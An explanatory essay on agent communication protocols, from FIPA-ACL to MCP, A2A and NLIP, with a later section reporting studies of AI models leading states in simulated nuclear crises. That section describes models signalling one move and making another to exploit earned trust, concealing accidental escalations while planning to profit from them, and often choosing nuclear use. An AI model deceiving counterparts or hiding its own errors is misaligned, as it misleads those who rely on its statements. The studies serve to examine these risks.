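The early languages drew on speech act theory, in which philosophers such as J. L. Austin and John Searle treated speaking as a way of doing things, such as promising or ordering. The same sentence, such as "the battery stops at six", can be a report, a promise or an order. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which grew out of a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, therefore labels each message with the act it performs and keeps the label separate from the content. An agent uses "tell" to state a fact and "ask" to put a question.

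Research groups developed their own dialects of KQML, and their agents could not talk to one another. Some programmers replaced nearly every label with a variant of "tell". The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit association of companies and universities in Geneva, tried to prevent this with a stricter standard, FIPA-ACL. FIPA (2002) defined 22 types of message, including "inform", "request", "agree", "refuse" and "not-understood". The grid agent's request would look roughly like this:

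| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Message type | Request | The act the sender performs |
| Sender and receiver | Grid agent, battery agent | Who is asking whom |
| Content | Battery 7: hold output | What the request is about |
| Language | FIPA-SL | The notation of the content |
| Ontology | Grid control | The vocabulary that defines the words |
| Protocol | FIPA-request | Which replies may follow |
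| Reply-with | Order 567 | A label for the answer to quote |

An ontology is a shared vocabulary that defines the things agents can talk about and how they relate. It could define "hold" as keeping the present power level until further notice, and include a separate word for stopping. Both companies would have to use the same version. If the battery agent did not know the ontology, it could answer "not-understood" and give the reason. This was the only message type that FIPA required every agent to support, and it also means that nothing has happened as a result of the original message. But an agent that defined "hold" differently would have no reason to send it.

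FIPA settled some ambiguities that people rarely notice. For example, "cancel" means only that the sender no longer intends the receiver to act. To stop an action already under way, the sender must send a separate request, which the receiver is free to ignore. A grid operator could therefore cancel a discharge order and find the battery still discharging, even though both agents had followed the rules.

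### FIPA's definition of "inform"

FIPA defined each message type by what the sender must believe before sending it and what effect the sender intends. When agent *i* informs agent *j* of a statement *φ*, these are:

Condition: Bᵢ*φ* ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼ*φ* ∨ Uifⱼ*φ*)

Intended effect: Bⱼ*φ*

Here Bᵢ*φ* means that *i* believes *φ*. Bifⱼ*φ* means that *j* believes either *φ* or its opposite, and Uifⱼ*φ* means that *j* is unsure but thinks one of the two is more likely. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ stand for "and", "or" and "not".

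In words, the battery agent may inform the grid agent that the output is 40 megawatts only if it believes this itself and does not believe that the grid agent already has a view about it. It intends the grid agent to come to believe it too, but this is not guaranteed, because the receiver decides how far to trust the sender. If the battery agent thinks the grid agent is unsure, it should send "confirm" instead, and if it thinks the grid agent believes something false, it should send "disconfirm".

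FIPA defined "request" in the same way. The sender must believe that the receiver is the one who would carry out the action and does not already have it as a goal. The intended effect is that the action gets done. In their course slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) trace this style of definition to 1979 work by Cohen and Perrault, and note that a speaker generally cannot force a hearer into a desired state of mind.

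The rule against telling receivers what they already know is awkward for safety, because a readback repeats an instruction to the agent that gave it. FIPA's "agree" comes close to a readback, since it repeats the requested action and adds any conditions, such as a low priority, but the battery agent would only be repeating the words "hold output".

### The beliefs nobody can check

A basic weakness of these definitions is that compliance is hard to verify. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, examined whether an independent observer could determine that an agent was following them. The observer can easily check the form of a message, but checking an "inform" requires knowing what the sender believed. If the battery agent informs the grid agent that the output is 40 megawatts while the meter shows zero, it may have broken the rule by stating something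 it did not believe, or it may have followed the rule and relied on a faulty sensor. The two companies could not tell which from the messages alone.

Inspecting an agent's program may not reveal what it believes. A simple program might have no list of beliefs, and two programs with identical lists can behave differently because of the rest of their code. FIPA accepted that an agent's goals and intentions might be only implicit in the structure of an ordinary program. This allowed any kind of software to use the language, but it also allowed designers to claim that almost any behaviour complied with the standard.

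Huget and Wooldridge (2004), in *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification*, offered a partial solution using model checking, in which software automatically tests whether a program with a finite number of states satisfies a specification written in logic. The checker needs a description of how the program works, which a battery operator is unlikely to give the grid company. The problem is worse with language models, because their developers do not write down beliefs that a checker could look up. A model's own account of its beliefs is unreliable, because models readily stick to wrong answers or abandon right ones when a user challenges them.

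### Meaning as a public commitment

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who made the same objection, proposed to define messages by what they publicly commit the parties to. At an auction, a raised hand counts as a bid whatever the person had in mind, and clicking "submit" in an online shop authorises the charge. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, writes a commitment as

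C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*)

which means that *x* is committed to *y*, within the group *G*, that *p* is or will be true. In the electricity example, *G* could be all the companies that have signed the grid's connection contract.

| Message | Main commitment | In the battery example |
|---|---|---|
| *x* informs *y* that *p* | *x* answers to *y* for the truth of *p* | The battery agent answers for its reading of 40 MW |
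| *x* promises *y* that *p* | *x* answers to *y* for bringing *p* about | The battery agent answers for staying at 40 MW |
| *x* requests *p* from *y* | *y* answers to *x* for bringing *p* about, once it has accepted | The battery agent answers for the new level after agreeing to it |
| *x* forbids *y* to do *p* | *y* answers to *x* for *p* not happening | The battery agent answers for not exceeding 40 MW |

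If the battery agent promises to stay within one megawatt of 40 between 17:00 and 18:00, anyone with the meter data can test whether

|*P*(*t*) − 40| ≤ 1 for every time *t* in that hour

where *P*(*t*) is the output in megawatts. The test requires no theory of what the agent believed.

Singh still treats sincerity as a commitment. An agent that informs another also commits itself to believing what it states and having grounds for it, but others can rarely detect a breach unless the agent contradicts itself. Because agents can break their commitments, the group also needs rules for breaches, such as a penalty or a substitute duty. A request binds the receiver only after it accepts, unless an earlier agreement already obliges it to. This approach suits electricity well, because operators sign contracts before they connect and meters record what they deliver, but it would be harder to apply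 to a statement that only the sender can check.

Commitments also do not settle what the content of a message means. If the battery agent promised to "hold output", both companies can agree that it made the promise but disagree about whether an output of zero keeps it, and the meter data cannot resolve that dispute.

### Why FIPA faded

FIPA became part of the engineering association IEEE in 2005, and its language never spread to the wider web. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) attributes this to the language's reliance on hand-built ontologies, which were rigid and hard to maintain, and its poor fit with the interfaces that web developers were adopting. To use FIPA's language, the grid company and every battery operator would have had to agree on each term, load the definitions into all their agents and update them together. With an ordinary web interface, the battery operator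 only had to publish instructions that a programmer could read.

The formal definitions were probably a smaller obstacle, because programmers could ignore them. JADE, a widely used software kit for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take them into account, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*. The add-on introduced checks based on the definitions, for example by rejecting an "inform" message that contained an action instead of a statement. Without it, agents could exchange well-formed FIPA messages without using the definitions of belief. FIPA could not enforce the definitions, since its members had no obligation to use its standards.

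The fixed list of message types caused trouble too. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, argues that one broad meaning per type rarely suits a real application, so developers add further meanings without documenting them. Singh would drop the universal list and let each application define its own messages in terms of commitments. A battery operator could then have one message for "keep this level" and another for "stop". C2SIM, the standard for military orders, has a similar advantage because it covers one field.

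### What MCP, A2A and NLIP settle

Language models reduced the need for a shared ontology, because they can often work out what an unfamiliar message means. The newer standards therefore mostly specify how agents connect and format their messages.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. The battery operator would run an MCP server that lists its tools, each with a description and a schema that defines the values it accepts. The grid agent picks a tool and sends a structured request, which the server can reject if values are missing or malformed. Requiring a "mode" of either "freeze" or "stop" would remove the ambiguity in "hold output". But MCP also allows a tool called "hold output" whose description merely repeats the phrase, in which case the grid agent's model has to guess which is meant.

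The version of 28 July 2026 no longer keeps a session open. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), each request now carries its own protocol version and details of the sender, so any of a company's servers can answer it. This makes large systems easier to run. But if two agents agreed in the morning that "hold" means "freeze", the application has to carry that agreement forward itself. The release also changed what happens when a server needs a confirmation or a missing value. The server now returns "input_required" with its questions, and the application repeats the call with the answers. The battery operator could use this to make the grid operator confirm any order that would cut 40 megawatts.

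Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents delegate work to one another. Each agent publishes a card, a small file at a standard web address that describes what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in. The grid agent reads the card and sends a task, and the battery agent reports the task's state, such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". According to VIPS's *A2A Task Handoff*, "input-required" means the agent is asking for clarification. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains A2A and MCP, notes in a list of changes that version 1.0 also has states for tasks that an agent rejects or that need a login. Cards can now carry a digital signature, which lets the grid agent verify that a card comes from the battery operator but doesn't guarantee that the card's description is clear or accurate.

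Under A2A, the grid agent sees the battery agent's card, a task number and a series of states, but not the battery agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a guiding principle. This opacity lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but it rules out definitions like FIPA's, which depend on what the other agent believes. When the battery agent reports "completed", the grid agent learns only that the battery agent considers the job finished, not whether it froze the output or stopped it.

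The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) prescribes the least. Ecma International, the industry body that standardised JavaScript, adopted it in December 2025 as ECMA-430. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the protocol's developers, describes a message with three required fields, which hold the format (such as text), the subformat (such as English) and the content. Optional fields can indicate the type of message and add labelled parts, for example to distinguish a pick-up location from a drop-off location.

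Under NLIP, each company's AI model translates the content into the company's own internal terms, so either company can reorganise its data without breaking the connection. But the two models may translate a valid NLIP message, such as "hold output", differently. Xing and colleagues call this risk "semantic drift" and recommend reducing it with labels, references to an ontology and local validation rules, none of which the message format requires.

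| | MCP | A2A | NLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 28 July 2026 | 1.0, March 2026 | ECMA-430, December 2025 |
| Maintainer | Agentic AI Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation | Ecma International |
| Discovery | List of tools from the server | Agent card | Not in the message format |
| Message | Named tool and its input values | Text, files, links or structured data | Format, subformat and content |
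| Task states | Optional extension | Built in | None |
| Identity | Web login standards | Signed cards and web login standards | Login tokens and three security profiles |
| Meaning of "hold output" | Tool's schema, if precise; otherwise the model | The receiving agent | Each side's model |

### Who maintains and uses them

In December 2025 Anthropic contributed MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, formed it with projects from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. A2A was then a separate Linux Foundation project, and had absorbed a competing protocol from IBM in August 2025. It moved to the new foundation in August 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Shared control matters to competing companies because none of them wants to depend on a rival's product plans. In February 2026 the foundation announced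 97 new members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

MCP's main software kits have close to half a billion downloads a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports fourfold growth this year. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly, but growth this large is good evidence of wide use. For A2A, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts supporters, which is weaker evidence, but it also reports working systems in supply chains, finance and insurance. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first big apps to connect, so that an assistant can start messages and calls.

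NLIP is at an earlier stage. AG2, an agent-building kit downloaded more than a million times a month, added support for it in April 2026, but the download count does not measure how many developers use NLIP.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on AI agents that supports industry-written standards and research on agents' security and identity. NIST doesn't maintain any of the protocols in this section, so companies can choose whether to adopt one unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

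### What the protocols leave open

Yuan and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols and judged from their specifications which functions each one explicitly supports.

| Function | Protocols with explicit support, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Delivering messages | 13 |
| Defining the form of messages | At least 12 |
| Keeping shared context | 8 |
| Verifying meaning and results | At least 4 |
| Asking for clarification | At least 3 |

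Only A2A, Agora and PXP clearly support clarification, and only Agora and PXP support all three functions that concern meaning. A2A partially supports verification, and MCP supports none of the three. Yuan and colleagues conclude that developers have to fill these gaps with instructions to the model and with custom software, which makes systems harder to connect and maintain.

The counts describe what is in the specifications, not how well agents understand each other. The verdict on MCP also seems harsh, since even before the July release an MCP server could ask the user for information in the middle of a task. A2A deserves less credit for clarification than the counts suggest, because "input-required" helps only if the battery agent notices that "hold output" is ambiguous. Software can implement either protocol flawlessly and still misread the order. The MCP project announced that its official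 Ruby software kit had passed 100% of its conformance tests, which is useful evidence that the kit handles the protocol correctly, but no such test can establish that two companies' models will interpret a phrase in the same way.

The Linux Foundation's A2A announcement credits the protocol with "a common semantic model", but in the same document Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls it "the syntactic layer" and hopes for richer semantics to come. A2A defines what its task states mean, but Muscariello's description is more accurate for the content of a task, which includes the words "hold output".

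Experiments give some idea of how much these gaps matter. The pairs of agents in *PARLEY* could write to each other freely, yet failed many of their puzzles. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues catalogued failures in seven systems of cooperating language-model agents. They attributed roughly a third to misalignment between the agents, such as not asking for clarification, withholding information or ignoring each other's contributions. Each system's agents came from a single developer, so agents from two companies could well do worse. Both studies used models that are no longer current, and neither compared protocols, so it is unknown how many of these failures a state like "input-required" would prevent.

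### Agreeing on a meaning once

Agora is designed to combine the flexibility of ordinary language with the precision of FIPA's ontologies. When the two agents first interact, they agree in plain language on what "hold" means, which units apply and what counts as success. They record the result in a protocol document. Software then calculates the document's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Later messages include the hash, and each agent can write a conventional program to handle them without calling its language model. If a message does not fit the protocol or the program fails, the agents can renegotiate in plain language.

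The hash ensures that both agents refer to the same version of the document. In a demonstration with 100 agents by Marro and colleagues (2024), Agora also cut the cost of communication to about a fifth of the cost in plain language alone. Its weak point is the first negotiation, because if the document still defines "hold" loosely, each model can write a different program from it, and the programs will repeat the mistake quickly and consistently. The agents could reduce this risk by adding worked examples to the document, such as an output of 40 megawatts that must stay at 40 after a "hold", and testing their programs on them before any real order.

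Only two of the nine actively maintained protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) let agents negotiate the form of their messages while running. Sander and colleagues doubt that one protocol can be the most versatile, the most efficient and the easiest to adopt at once. A message format that can express anything takes more effort to interpret, and one that machines process efficiently takes more effort to set up. The researchers expect several protocols to work together in layers, as they do on the internet.

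### Readable messages and machine-only codes

Plain-language messages take time and computing power mainly because a model has to write and read them. Sending them takes less. The developers of NLIP compared it with A2A in a customer-support system of three agents. NLIP's delay was 8.4 to 9.6 times shorter on two computers and about four times shorter on a faster one. Most of the difference came from opening connections. When the software reused connections, NLIP's advantage fell to 2.75 times on one machine and 1.27 times on another. The measurements exclude the time the models take to run, so they do not show that plain language is efficient.

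Agents can use a compact code without running a model, and people can still inspect it. A passenger couldn't understand the message one TCAS unit sends to restrict another's direction, but its format is public and an investigator can decode it years later. A battery order containing a numeric level and an end time would be just as short, and it would be easier to audit than prose because a program could search millions of such orders for any that exceeded a limit.

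Codes that agents develop themselves have no published definitions that people can use to interpret them. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained two agents to bargain over books, hats and balls. When both agents learned from negotiating with each other, their English drifted into repetitive phrases that no longer made sense to people. The researchers changed the training because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people. Some newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm.

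Language models can go further and exchange their internal states, the long lists of numbers they compute while processing a text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments conveys at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits

with each fragment it writes. A state made up of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much, although much of that may be redundant. In 2025 Ramesh and Li paused one model partway through its computation, merged in the state of another model and let the first one continue. This improved results by up to 27% compared with plain language and used less than a quarter of the computing power.

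Such an exchange might prevent the misunderstanding about the battery. The grid agent's state at the word "hold" would probably reflect both the overloaded line it had just read about and the intention to stop the output. A text message would omit that context unless the agent spelled it out. But if the battery agent did the wrong thing, investigators would have only lists of numbers. Researchers can extract some information from such lists, but not reliably enough to settle a dispute between two companies. The companies would also need compatible models or a trained converter, and would have to share the internal data that A2A lets them keep private. For now, exchanging internal states is more practical within one company's system than between companies.

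Messages that engineers can read are useful even when nothing goes wrong. When IBM prepared a demonstration of two agents that repair telecoms equipment, the team could display the agents' NLIP messages on a console without building anything extra, whereas an older component needed a special interface. This is only one example, and it comes from the protocol's own developers.

A readable log can still mislead engineers, because an agent may leave out the reason for an order or write "hold output", which two engineers may interpret as differently as the agents did. Grid operators could guard against this by requiring the battery agent to reply with the output it plans to deliver, in megawatts, before it changes anything. If the agent replied "0 MW from 17:00", a simple program could compare that with the 40 megawatts in the grid operator's schedule and stop the order.

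## AI models sending and reading signals in simulated nuclear crises

A state in a nuclear crisis may gain when its rival misreads its intentions. For example, it may want to hide a planned attack or make an empty threat look serious. A grid operator and a battery company, by contrast, both lose when an agent misreads an order, so each has a reason to make its messages clear. Researchers have put AI models in charge of states in simulated nuclear crises and compared what the models announced with what they did.

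### Why rivals doubt each other

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy in the 1960s, argued that a threat works only if the other side believes it. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would probably be suicidal, so the other side has good reason to suspect a bluff. In simple terms, a threatened state does better to give way when

*pD* > *V*

where *p* is the probability that standing firm leads to a nuclear strike, *D* is the damage from the strike and *V* is the value of what the state would give up. Nobody doubts that *D* is enormous, so the contest is mostly about *p*. A leader can raise *p* by making retreat costly, for example with a public promise, or by letting a crisis become so dangerous that war could start without either side choosing it. A threat also needs a credible reassurance, because a state that expects an attack whatever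 it does gains nothing by giving way.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1976 how leaders misread such signals. They tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe about a rival. They also know that their own precautions are defensive and assume the rival knows it too. If both sides do this, each can mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack, and hostility grows even though neither side wanted war.

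### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

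On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action. The two did not have to match. It chose both from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions, border clashes and limited nuclear strikes to full nuclear war. The models read only verbal descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each one a hidden value between −95 and 1,000. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

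Neither model saw its rival's signal until the next turn, when it also saw the action. A signal therefore could not warn or reassure the rival about the move it described. It mainly affected a model's reputation, because each model received a record of its rival's last five signals and actions, and serious breaches stayed on the record for longer. Payne also added accidents, in which the game replaced a model's chosen action with one up to three rungs higher. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of this happening, and only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was unintended.

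### Signals, actions and forecasts

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Rival's action minus forecast, on average | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |

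Payne counted a signal and an action as matching if they were less than 50 points apart. This is lenient at the bottom of the ladder, where the rungs are close together. A model that announced artillery exchanges (60) and then launched an all-out conventional war (100) was still counted as matching. At the nuclear level, a difference of one rung counted as a mismatch. Part of the fall in Claude's match rate, from 84% for low-level actions to 27% for those between 200 and 500, may therefore be due to the spacing of the rungs.

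The spacing does not explain why the gaps ran mostly in one direction. In that middle range, Claude's actions went further than its signals 70% of the time and fell short 3% of the time. In one game it signalled that it would deploy tactical nuclear weapons forward but threatened its rival's cities instead. Payne considers this a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Claude's private explanations support this reading, although a model's explanation does not prove how it reached its choice.

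The forecasts were often close, but the average error of 85 points is large on Payne's ladder, where 97 points separate a formal diplomatic protest from general mobilisation. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. The models did not always change their forecasts when they noticed a danger. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into full nuclear war.

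Another game between the same two models shows how much the timing of a signal matters. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but took only conventional action. On turn 19, it signalled a campaign of multiple tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, which an accident again escalated to full nuclear war. Gemini had concluded that its rival was bluffing and forecast a conventional offensive. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for not following through, but its last signal was accurate, and Gemini could not see it until the strike had happened.

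Threats usually failed to make a rival back down. Of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", 27% were followed by a de-escalation on the next turn. In about 650 moves, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The scoring rule probably contributed to this, since the side that chose the less escalatory action lost territory.

### Accidents that no model admitted

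Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. The game told the affected model what had happened and prompted it to consider telling its rival. Payne found that no model said its escalation had been unintended. Some planned to benefit from the confusion. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now overestimated its recklessness, and that this would help Gemini keep the territory it had gained.

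The rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human error of explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The comparison is fair, but the models also had reason to be suspicious. Accidents affected about 7% of moves, while the models' actions went well beyond their signals in 10 to 24%.

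An admission might not have helped much. Suppose a state escalates and then sends a message *m*, "that was an accident". The rival should update its odds as follows:

odds after *m* = odds before *m* × P(*m* | accident) / P(*m* | deliberate)

where P(*m* | accident) is the probability that a state would send the message after a real accident, and P(*m* | deliberate) is the probability that it would send it after escalating on purpose. If the second is as high as the first, the fraction is 1 and the message changes nothing, however clear its wording. A costly signal makes the fraction larger. If the rival's odds of an accident were 1 to 9, and states that had escalated on purpose were only a ninth as likely to pull their forces back afterwards, a withdrawal would raise the odds to even.

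### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of these that it played against other models. It signalled and showed restraint, and its rivals learned that they could safely escalate. In the twelve games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to cities and a final warning). Claude behaved much the same in both kinds of game, but won all six against other models without a deadline and only two of six with one.

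In one of those losses, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. A record of past signals can mislead when the sender's situation has changed, because a player about to lose for good has less reason to hold back than it had ten turns earlier.

The deadlines came with other pressures, so they may not explain the whole change. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, whoever held more territory on the last turn won everything. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. Even at its most aggressive, GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, although it reached that level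 twice by accident. Gemini was the only model that chose it.

### Whether the models or the games cause escalation

Earlier experiments also produced escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models chose from 27 options over a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear use, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted it. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were considerably affected by changes to the scenario. These studies used models that are now several generations old.

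One explanation for the escalation is the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that writing about nuclear strategy contains far more reasoning about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect the design of the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which the AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players tested nuclear weapons as a show of force but avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also lacked the menu of options in Payne's,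 so they do not know which difference mattered.

Two other studies also tested GPT-5.2. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real states in 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory and the rival could not retaliate.

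| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Advise a state in a crisis (Jensen and colleagues) | Under 2% of answers |
| Lead a state, no deadline (Payne) | 17% of games |
| Lead a state, with a deadline (Payne) | 100% of games |
| Make the last move, no retaliation possible (Touchent) | 93–100% of runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one when answering a question. Payne's figures also count any action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, including threats against cities. Still, the wide range for one model is strong evidence that the rules and goals greatly affect its behavior, as League and Dawson suspect. The choice of model also matters, since Claude and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under the same rules.

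In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models chose nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use. Threats made up 8 to 22% of answers about escalation, depending on the model. Each model received every question five times, and in 24% of the escalation questions it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in strategy.

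The language a model reasons in can change whether it launches. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when it was already winning, launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. In another test with an English prompt, telling the model to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93% to 37%. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. Two allied governments could therefore give the same model the same facts in their own languages and receive different advice.

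The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-played Russia in an Arctic crisis. The AI applied realistic pressure through economic coercion and deniable actions. It was worse at imitating a leader's psychology, friction between institutions and the volatile decisions that the institute considers typical of Russia in a crisis. A team that practised only against such an opponent might learn to expect more consistent behaviour than a real rival would show.

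### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automating the launch decision can also be a signal. A leader who hands that decision to a computer can no longer back down at the last moment, which should make the threat more credible. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system known as Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

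*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested how people in Britain interpret nuclear threats. In its scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against Russian forces. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
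|---|---|---|---|
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it reduce support for defying the threat? | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by 9 percentage points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect |

Puzzlingly, the politicians became more willing to back down even though they did not think a strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their own estimates or found it easier to justify giving in to a machine. The sample was small (117 participants), so the result needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

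The experiment also removed the hardest part of the problem, verification, by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, a state could falsely claim to have an automatic launch system, and a rival would struggle to check what the software did. An inspection would help, but someone could change the code afterward.

If the system is real, the danger that makes it credible threatens both sides. Suppose its sensors had a 0.1% chance per day of mistaking something else for an attack. The chance of at least one false launch in a 30-day crisis would be

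1 − (1 − 0.001)³⁰ ≈ 3%

even if both governments wanted peace throughout. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but warn that some leaders may be tempted by them.

### When two states mean different things by deterrence

A sincere signal can still fail because the two sides understand the purpose of such signals differently. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that this is true of Russia and the West. In Western usage, deterrence mainly means threatening a response to keep the other side from acting. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and includes acting early to limit a rival. Russian doctrine combines nuclear, conventional and information measures, and deliberately leaves the rival uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

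A Russian commander might move missiles forward to make NATO hold back. If a Western AI tool had learned to label such movements as preparation for an attack, NATO might raise its alert level in response. A Russian tool could then interpret the higher alert as proof that Russia needed to do more to restrain NATO. This is the spiral Jervis described, except that the assumptions behind it would be inside software, where officers might not notice them. Speed would make the spiral worse by leaving officers less time to question the labels.

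The argument is plausible, but Zatsepina bases it on doctrine and official statements and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. Some evidence also suggests that models can take a state's own doctrine into account. When Jensen and colleagues examined a small sample of answers in detail, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A tool could therefore present a Russian and a Western reading of the same movement side by side, but its designers would have to ask for both.

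### Warning and advice in real crises

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a US law that calls for keeping a human in the loop and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden on human control. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody was giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models were already advising human strategists.

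The games are poor forecasts of what a government would do, because real leaders can delay, consult allies or propose an option the game doesn't offer, and they have their own lives to lose. The games are more useful as tests of the advice a leader might receive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, reports concern among its advisers that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient (NTI, 2025). A president who keeps the launch decision but sees a rival's movements only through an AI summary could base that decision on a misreading.

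An AI system that merged satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one assessment might hide the kind of disagreement that let Petrov doubt the computer in 1983. A safer system would keep the sources separate and show officers where they conflict. Officers should also ask for advice several times, because a single run would not reveal that a model recommends a nuclear threat in only two runs out of five.

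### What a common code cannot settle

Payne's game gave both sides a better common language than real rivals have. They chose signals and actions from the same list, with the same descriptions, so "nuclear posturing" had the same definition for both. They still misjudged each other because they could understand a signal without being able to tell whether the sender meant it.

The shared list made broken promises easy to recognise. Without it, a model could not have checked whether its rival had done what it announced. Public commitments have the same advantage for software agents. Being easily caught gives a state that cares about its reputation a reason to keep its word, but an honest record is also useful to a state that wants to deceive its rival once, when the stakes are highest.

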